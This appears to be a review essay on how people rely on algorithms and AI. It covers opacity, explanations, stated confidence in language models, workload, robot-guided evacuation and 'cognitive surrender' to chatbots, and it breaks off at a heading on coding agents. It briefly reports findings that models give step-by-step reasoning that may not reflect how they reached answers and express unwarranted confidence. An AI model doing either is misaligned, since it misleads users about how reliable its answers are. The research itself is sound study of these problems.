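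Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In three studies with paid forecasting tasks, participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own. If a small amount of control can overcome reluctance without giving people any insight into how the algorithm produces its forecasts, lack of understanding was probably not the main obstacle for these participants. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms, and those that did made fewer errors.

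Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people who knew nothing about the quality of a prediction followed it more closely when it appeared to come from an algorithm than from a person. These people could not see how the algorithm worked, so opacity did not prevent reliance. However, *Recommendation as Generalization* cites Logg's finding that people preferred human experts for subjective decisions, which fits the joke experiments.

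People can both favour algorithms and avoid them if they start with a favourable stereotype and then revise it too sharply when they see errors. Subjective matters are an exception, since many people doubt from the outset that a machine can judge such things. On this reading, reliance depends mostly on what people expect of the machine and how they see it perform, and opacity reduces reliance further when something goes wrong.

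### A clear model that people followed no more closely

Comparing a machine with a human changes many things at once, including expectations and responsibility. To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers need to compare two versions of the same machine that differ only in what the user can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

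Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a statistical model. The model took either two or eight features of an apartment, multiplied each by a fixed number and added up the results. Some people could see those numbers, such as $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while for others the model was a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

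In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learned the true prices, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it, on a five-point scale, than people with the opaque eight-feature model. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. People again followed the clear model no more closely than the opaque one, and they no longer reported more confidence in it.

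On ordinary apartments, people who had a model made better estimates than those without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying its predictions. The clear version of the model did not reduce this underuse.

To allow for people who were already close to the model's figure, the third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a measure called weight of advice. Participants priced every apartment before they met the model, and again afterwards. If *u*₁ is the first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the final estimate, then

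weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|.

The score measures how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 scores 0.5, and someone who adopts the prediction outright scores 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no meaningful difference in scores between the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. Another group saw the opaque model's predictions labelled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as people who knew they came from a model. The researchers suspect that the preference for algorithms that Logg found disappeared here because people judged twelve apartments and could form their own view of the advice.

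Each test ended with two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model did not account for that ratio and priced them much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected its price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not, even though those workings showed the number that caused the mistake, $350,000 per bathroom.

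The researchers suggest that the extra figures distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, supports this. Some participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again made smaller corrections than people with the opaque one if they didn't see the message, but there was no significant difference between the two groups if they did. The clear model also showed no disadvantage in the third experiment, where people looked at each apartment and priced it before they saw any model.

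In the first two experiments, people's estimates for ordinary apartments were less accurate and further from the model's predictions with the clear eight-feature model than with the other versions. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. But it suggests that showing people how a complicated machine works can make them rely on it less even when relying on it would help.

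These experiments are strong evidence against a general rule that people follow clear machines more closely, but weaker evidence about machines that are hard to understand. Hiding a short sum is a mild form of opacity, and participants had seen the model tested against ten real prices, so they knew a good deal about how large its errors could be. They also received a flat fee regardless of how well they did. A doctor who is responsible for the result might care more about how the machine reached its decision.

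### How strong is the link across studies?

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They call this correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in their results. Squaring it shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with variation in explainability.

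Results vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis calculate that 78% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Based on the spread they report, the true correlation could plausibly range from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the system and the setting. Explanations appear to raise trust substantially in some cases and not at all in others.

The pooled figure also measures trust, which is a poor guide to reliance. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. In the studies that Patton collected, the average correlation between stated trust and reliance was only 0.15. If explainability affected reliance only through trust, multiplying the two figures would give a correlation of about 0.03 between explainability and reliance, which few experiments could detect.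 This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different kinds of machine and Patton's describes differences between people. Even so, it makes the null results with apartment prices less surprising.

Reviews of professional users have found similar results. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell in two, depending on the explanation. Several studies were very small, including one with two physicians. Among the larger ones, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan found that those who saw an AI system's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. But this survey can't show that explainability increased trust, because physicians who already liked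 the system may have described it as clear. An experiment in which 223 physicians read X-rays with and without annotations found that the annotations had little or no effect on trust.

Rosenbacke also describes interviews in which physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations they found long or redundant, or that delayed them. Some said the effort of understanding certain decisions through their explanations would make them reluctant to use the tool at all.

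Other properties of a machine seem to matter more than explainability. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Schaefer and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and the characteristics of the automation, compared with 0.16 for the characteristics of the person using it. The 0.41 correlation is about twice the one for explainability and corresponds to about 17% of the differences in trust. It covers the machine's characteristics as a group, so it does not show the effect of reliability alone. But in the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, making a machine more reliable raised both trust and reliance.

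Even reliability does not always change how much people use a machine. In the soldier task, students who saw the program's verdict first relied on it about equally whether it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that better performance increases use only when it leads users to rate the machine above themselves. The same threshold would apply to transparency, so an explanation that raises trust from low to moderate may not change behaviour if the person still thinks they can do better alone.

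### When opacity does reduce reliance

Opacity is most likely to reduce reliance when people are deciding whether to use a machine at all, and the alternative is a human whose thinking seems familiar. Cadario's participants faced this choice, as does a patient choosing an app or a hospital considering a diagnostic system. The participants had no record of the algorithm's performance, so their impression of how it worked influenced them more. The effect should be weaker when users can see that a machine has a good record, or when they can treat its answer as one opinion among several.

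Much of the disagreement between experiments may come from the kind of choice they gave people. Yeomans, Dietvorst and the coupon experiments had people choose between a machine and a human, often themselves, and many rejected the machine. Logg and Poursabzi-Sangdeh gave people a prediction and let them decide how far to move towards it, and few relied on it less because it was opaque. Dietvorst's remedy of letting people adjust the forecast changed the first kind of choice into the second, because they no longer had to hand over the whole decision. No experiment covered here varied both the type of choice and the machine's opacity, so this explanation is a conjecture.

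Opacity also does harm when users see the machine make an error. Explaining the error can preserve their trust, as it did for the students looking for soldiers, but it can also lead people to keep trusting a machine they shouldn't. Users may need only a warning about where the machine tends to fail, or its stated confidence in the case at hand, neither of which requires showing them how the machine works.

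Most of this research concerns systems that classify or predict. Atf and Lewis focused on AI that does not generate text or images, so applying their figure to language models would be risky. Language models are among the most opaque machines, yet many people rely on them. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an MIT study in which non-experts tended to accept a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the errors. The clinicians' knowledge of medicine presumably protected them, because they could see no more of the model's process than the non-experts could.

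Opacity may not reduce people's reliance on language models, because the models do not seem opaque. They can give reasons in fluent prose for almost any answer. Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin which found that a model's step-by-step reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. A user who reads such reasoning can feel that they understand a decision when they do not. In Cadario's experiments, such a feeling was enough to make people more willing to use the machine.

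## What do people do when a machine shows that it is unsure?

A language model can give fluent reasons for an answer it almost did not produce. The user then does not know how the model reached the answer, which is opacity, and has the separate problem of not knowing how likely the answer is to be right.

Hidden reasons and low confidence can occur separately. A deep neural network may classify one photograph with near certainty and the next with very little confidence, and nobody can follow its calculation in either case. By contrast, people could read every number in the clear apartment-price model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested, but the model didn't indicate which prices were likely to be far off.

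### Stated confidence and its calibration

Stated confidence is a machine's report of how likely it is to be right in a given case. It can be a percentage, a label such as "highly confident" or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes where the numbers usually come from. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averages its trees' probabilities, while a neural network usually takes its probabilities from its last layer.

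A machine's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the machine is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

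Stated confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. If the aid in the earlier 100-case example reported its overall accuracy, 82%, as its confidence in every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not tell which answers to doubt. Stated confidence also has to discriminate, meaning that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

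Suppose the user in the example follows the aid whenever its confidence is high and otherwise decides alone. The table shows how the result depends on where the aid shows high confidence.

| Where the aid shows high confidence | Correct in 80 ordinary cases | Correct in 20 unusual cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary cases, no unusual ones | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| All ordinary cases and 10 unusual ones | 72 | 12.5 | 84.5 |
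| All 100 cases | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| 70 ordinary cases, no unusual ones | 70.5 | 15 | 85.5 |

In the second row, the aid wrongly shows high confidence in half of the unusual cases. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 50%, its calibration error is only four percentage points, but that error eliminates half of the five extra answers that stated confidence could have added. An aid can therefore look well calibrated on average and still mislead people in the cases that matter most.

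The gains also depend on the user being more accurate than the aid when the aid's confidence is low. If the user were also right only half the time in the unusual cases, deciding those cases alone would not help, and the total would stay at 82 even with perfect labels.

### Confidence scores that change reliance but not accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction for each of 40 individuals, then chose whether to keep it or use a model's. Half of the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals.

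When participants could not see the model's confidence score, they switched to its prediction about equally often whether the score was high or low. Seeing the score made them switch much more often when it was above 80%, but made little difference when it was lower. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to use the model before seeing its prediction. Showing the score therefore increased reliance overall, mainly where relying on the model was appropriate.

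However, final predictions were no more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so their own judgment was no better than the model's when its confidence was low.

A second experiment replaced the score with an explanation, a chart of how much each fact about the person had pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that a chart with facts pushing in both directions would warn people that the prediction was doubtful. The explanation did not change how often people switched, at any level of confidence. Only nine people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

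In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested whether reporting a machine's confidence and explaining its advice work better together. They had 131 students choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 simulated missions. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also reported being "highly confident", which they knew meant it was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%. Each student completed half the missions with a display that showed how the adviser had scored the vehicles and half without it.

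Confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. High confidence did make the students more inclined to agree with the adviser, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 91% of its correct recommendations when it was highly confident, compared with 87% when it was somewhat confident, and rejected 64% of its wrong ones, compared with 74%.

Tatasciore and colleagues expected that when the adviser showed low confidence, students would check the detailed display, where they could find its mistakes. They found no sign of this, and the display helped about as much with confidence information as without it. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct prompt in a similar task, telling people to take their time and check the display when their trust was inappropriate. This did not make them more accurate either.

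The students may have had little to gain from the labels. Their acceptance and rejection rates imply that they were right on about 88% of the highly confident missions, while accepting every recommendation there would have made them right on 90%. On the somewhat confident missions they were right about 82% of the time, the same as in practice without advice. Following the labels strictly would have improved their total score by only about one percentage point.

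Older experiments also give mixed results on whether confidence information helps. Tatasciore and colleagues describe one by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. But when the aid's confidence was low, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. If that advice had been right 60% of the time, rejecting all of it would have discarded more good advice than bad.

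Bartlett and McCarley, by contrast, found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty to people who were judging whether an image had more blue or orange dots. It made no difference whether the aid gave a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1.

Behzad and colleagues found more encouraging results in another income task, with 272 people and an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Confidence scores helped participants judge when to trust the system, even though the researchers had chosen cases so that the scores were misleadingly high for half of its errors. Telling participants how accurate the system had been on similar individuals seemed to work slightly better. Any information about the system's performance improved results, even just being told that it was 80% accurate, so some of the improvement may have come from people following a good system more often.

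### When a language model says "I'm not sure"

Language models usually express doubt in words, and people respond strongly to the exact wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". They relied on it 68% of the time even with the neutral "I would answer it's", so people tend to take the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence.

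In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's expressions of doubt help people reach the right answer. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most would not be able to answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and some participants could also see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For two groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to a random half of the AI's answers. One group saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

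| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and were more accurate, but still did no better than people who had no AI. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, which could have been due to chance.

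Random expressions of doubt made people more accurate, even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they made people check. Participants who saw first-person doubt reported doing their own search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. When the AI was wrong, doubt raised the share of people who got the question right from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, doubt lowered that share only from 92.2% to 89.2%, presumably because checking usually confirmed the answer.

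On those figures, when a system expresses doubt at random, the gain on wrong answers outweighs the loss on right ones only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time. This threshold is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. A more accurate system would need to express doubt selectively.

### How well do language models' expressions of confidence track their accuracy?

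Selective doubt requires a model to have some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared such a signal with what users could infer from the model's text. For multiple-choice questions, the signal was the probability that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned to their chosen answers. For trivia questions, they used a similar method with GPT-4o. They showed people the models' explanations, but not the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

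The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored about 0.6, only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they were also too confident in the models. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right.

Steyvers and colleagues next had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They then picked out the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability, rather than running a new experiment in which it always did. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because, as in the census experiment, they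 had little knowledge of their own to draw on. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time.

Newer models do not necessarily have such a useful internal signal on harder tasks. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it out from 24 similar ones. The probabilities behind the model's moves implied 97% confidence on average, but it was right only 53% of the time. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one reduced the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15, although the discrimination score was still only 0.65.

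When asked how confident they were, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 reported less confidence as instructions became vaguer, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and reported confidence barely changed. The models also rarely expressed doubt unprompted. When they worked from images, they asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of instructions.

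Poelitz and colleagues then showed recordings of the puzzle to 210 people, most of whom could not see which piece the model had placed. With only the model's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and, on moves they knew were wrong, an expression of doubt. People then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

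The researchers had used the correct answers to decide where the model would express doubt, so no real model could do this as well. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, which detected errors barely better than chance, people still followed the expressed doubts but did not make better decisions. Misplaced doubt may have been less harmful in the medical experiment because people there could look up the answer.

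Training may be part of the problem. Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument that people's ratings of answers, which developers use to train models, can penalise expressions of doubt. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current models default to confident, fluent answers and cannot reliably express uncertainty. That accurately describes what users see, but the models' internal probabilities can be informative, as they were for the multiple-choice and trivia questions.

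### Can people learn to correct a machine's confidence?

Poor calibration would matter less if users learned to adjust for it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots in different colours, saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and said whether the AI was right. They were then told whether they had been correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

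People's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident. Both groups ended up about as accurate as people whose AI was calibrated. A fourth group, whose AI was more often right when its confidence was low, improved from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of its members never properly learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

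log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much they heed its stated confidence. Both change after each trial, by an amount that depends on how wrong the person's expectation was. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69. Someone with those values would read a stated confidence of 90% as 89%, but would read 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. New users may therefore take high stated confidence roughly at face value but read low stated confidence as higher than it is, although people varied widely.

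These conditions were unusually good for learning, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Experience can teach a user to read "90%" as "70%", but not to tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with the same confidence. Many users of language models also never find out which answers were wrong.

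Other recent work suggests that a machine's stated confidence may only modestly influence what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were surer of their own decisions when an AI system's certainty was high, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering task, and that the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

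### Does admitting doubt drive people away?

A system that admits doubt might lose users to one that always sounds sure, even if its answers are just as good. The medical experiment gives some support for this, since people who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system again. One complained that it was "very non-committal". However, that system was right only half the time and expressed doubt at random, so the experiment doesn't show that people would abandon a good system for admitting doubt.

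The usual reply is that calibrated doubt reduces reliance only where people should rely less. In the 100-case example, a user who sees correct labels follows the aid 80 times instead of 100 and gets five more cases right. The experiments with calibrated confidence broadly support this reply. Participants in the census experiment relied on the model more overall when they saw its confidence, and students in the vehicle task trusted the adviser no less when it reported its confidence.

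Even so, calibrated doubt can lead people to reject correct answers. The students rejected more correct recommendations when the adviser was only somewhat confident, although an answer with 60% confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong. Rejecting such answers makes sense only if the user can do better alone or can check them. When doubt is poorly placed, as with the models in the puzzle task, users also lose correct answers in cases that were not doubtful.

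A designer still has room to err on the side of caution. The aid in the example could show needless doubt in 33 of the 80 ordinary cases before its user would do better to ignore the labels and follow it every time. The user may not put up with so much doubt, though. The medical experiment took about 20 minutes and the vehicle experiment two hours, so neither could show whether people would keep using such a system for months.

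Wording may also affect this. People were no less willing to use the medical search engine when it expressed doubt impersonally, perhaps because they more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question than the system. But impersonal wording was less effective at stopping them from accepting wrong answers. A company that wanted to keep users would therefore have a reason to choose impersonal wording, even though it protected them less.

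## How do workload, time pressure and hard tasks change reliance?

Most experiments on explanations and stated confidence give people one decision at a time and plenty of time to make it. Pilots and plant operators often do several things at once, and may have to act on a machine's answer before they can decide whether to believe it. This pressure could make people rely on the machine more or less. Ranes and colleagues cite some research in which people used automation more on demanding tasks, to save effort, and other research in which they used it less, because they felt more vulnerable or less in control.

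### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that in complicated situations, people may prefer their own judgement to an opaque machine's because their own feels familiar and the machine's becomes harder to assess. They can't see whether its method still suits the circumstances, and they may never have watched it handle a similar case.

The opposite prediction is that people defer to the machine in complicated situations, because those situations also take longer to check. Suppose a machine proposes an action that has a 1% chance of being wrong. A careful check would catch half of such errors, and each error would take an hour to fix. On average, checking saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 minutes, or 18 seconds. A user who needs more than 18 seconds to check would save time, on average, by accepting the action unread.

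On a harder task, checking the machine's work takes longer and probably catches fewer errors, so it is less likely to be worth the time. But the machine may also make more errors on hard tasks, and those errors may be more serious. If an error took ten hours to fix, three minutes of checking would be worthwhile.

### Trust against self-confidence

In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray reported that operators tended to use an automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted their own manual control, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher.

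*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant. In one, an equation that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for most of the variance in how operators used three automatic controllers. Another experiment introduced different faults, and the same kind of equation still described what operators did. Their personal biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

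This account can explain why the same difficulty may increase or decrease reliance. An operator who rates trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 and self-confidence at 7 would run the pump by hand. If a disturbance lowers trust to 4 and self-confidence to 6, the operator has even more reason to stay on manual. If it lowers trust to 5 but self-confidence to 3, the operator should hand over the pump, despite trusting the controller less than before.

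The comparison is less helpful when a person has too many tasks to do them all by hand. They might be better than the machine at every task and still have to give it some.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues studied people in that position at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Their 17 aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four five-minute trials on a simulator, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of the four tasks at any time. If their performance on a task fell too low, a prompt suggested automating it. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

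The aviators used the automation about equally at both reliability levels. Ranes and colleagues suggest that 70% reliability may already have seemed good enough to people who had four tasks to do. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference.

Reported trust did not predict use either. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about how inclined they were to trust automation in general. After each trial, they filled in another about their trust in this automation. Those who were more trusting in general also rated this automation higher. But neither score predicted how long they left it on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt.

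The type of task mattered more. The aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, both of which need continuous attention. They did so in only 25 trials for communications and 24 for system monitoring.

Aviators' workload averaged 20.8 on the simulator's rating scale when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. This fits the prediction that busy people defer to the machine, but workload was not assigned at random, so something else may have affected both workload and whether aviators followed prompts.

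Automation stayed on longer when aviators started it themselves than when they responded to a prompt. Ranes and colleagues conclude that a sense of control encourages people to keep using automation. Timing could explain some of the difference, because aviators could switch automation on at the start of a task, whereas prompts appeared only after performance had slipped.

The aviators scored about one point higher on the task for each additional 10% of the time they had the automation on. However, they did not report a lower workload when they used it more, perhaps because they kept watching what it did.

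With only 17 aviators, the experiment could easily have missed a weak link between trust and use. In a group this small, a correlation between two scores measured once per person would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, which is about three times the average of 0.15 that Patton found across studies.

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, say that workload and fatigue affect how often operators overrule a machine and where they look. They also say that operators rely more on an autonomous system when they are far away from it, because they have less information of their own.

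### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a dramatic case of people deferring to a machine in a staged fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in.

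According to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it guide them badly. The researchers then tried worse failures with small groups. In one test, volunteers saw the robot stop and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

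Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, because the familiar way out led through smoke, and a robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting may still know where the exits are. The dark-room result is stronger evidence of overtrust. The main experiment had no comparison group without an emergency, so it can't show that urgency made people follow the robot. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but the volunteers may equally have assumed that a robot in a university building, with that label on its side, was there for a purpose.

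Later work supports this result. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a more distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it.

People behaved quite differently in online simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. One version paid a bonus of up to a dollar for a fast exit, and the other gave participants 60 seconds to escape an imaginary emergency. The table shows how many of those who used the robot in the first maze chose it again for the second.

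| Version | Robot guided well in the first maze | Robot guided badly in the first maze |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Imaginary emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

The imaginary emergency made people less forgiving of a bad guide. It also made them more cautious from the start. For the first maze, 70% chose the robot, compared with 85% when only money was at stake, and many said they did not want to trust a machine with their life. The robots in the two versions looked different, which may have affected the results.

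In the bonus version, 20 of the 42 people who went back to a bad guide did not say they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 said they were curious. When little is at stake, people may rely on a machine just to see what it will do, which further weakens the link between trust and behaviour. In the emergency version, trust and use were closely correlated (0.75 in the second maze). But the survey question was about people's trust in the robot when they made that same decision, so a close match is unsurprising.

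Unlike the people in the smoke, the maze players chose before the clock started, and the researchers had told them that about half of people survived without a robot. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in real emergencies are often tense, confused and easily influenced, and react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. If so, experiments in calm conditions will underestimate how readily people follow a faulty machine in an emergency.

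### Cognitive surrender

People may also stop checking a machine when nobody is hurrying them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) say that people show "cognitive surrender" when they adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator for one step of a problem, where people still do the reasoning themselves.

Their three main experiments used seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others.

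In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of anyway. A better measure is the percentage of puzzles that people solved with and without access to the chatbot, which the table shows.

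| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People did no worse overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. In the first experiment, they solved about 51% of the puzzles with it and 46% without it. But they could not tell when to ignore it. They also rated their confidence higher with the chatbot, at 77% compared with 65% for people working alone.

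The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit did not make people rely more on the chatbot, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People consulted it on 50% of puzzles with the limit and 54% without, and followed its wrong answers about equally often. The limit lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points without the chatbot and 13 with it. A likely explanation for why reliance did not rise is that typing a question and reading the reply also take time.

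In the third experiment, some of the 450 people worked as before, while the others received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Pay and feedback together raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People who had both also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they were more selective as well as more suspicious. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback caused the change. The chatbot no longer improved results for people who had both, who solved 63% of puzzles with it and 64% without it.

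Unlike the aviators, people who reported more trust in AI relied on it more, and in the first experiment they were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led them to report more trust in it.

Shaw and Nave regard cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. Their experiments recorded what people asked and answered, not how hard they thought, so some may have considered a wrong answer carefully and found it convincing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit that they did not know, even when they were paid for accuracy, which is a different sign of reduced scrutiny. Higher stakes affected whether the advice replaced their judgement or only informed it. The AI in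 that study was almost always wrong, so people might react differently to one that is usually right.

### Supervising a coding agent

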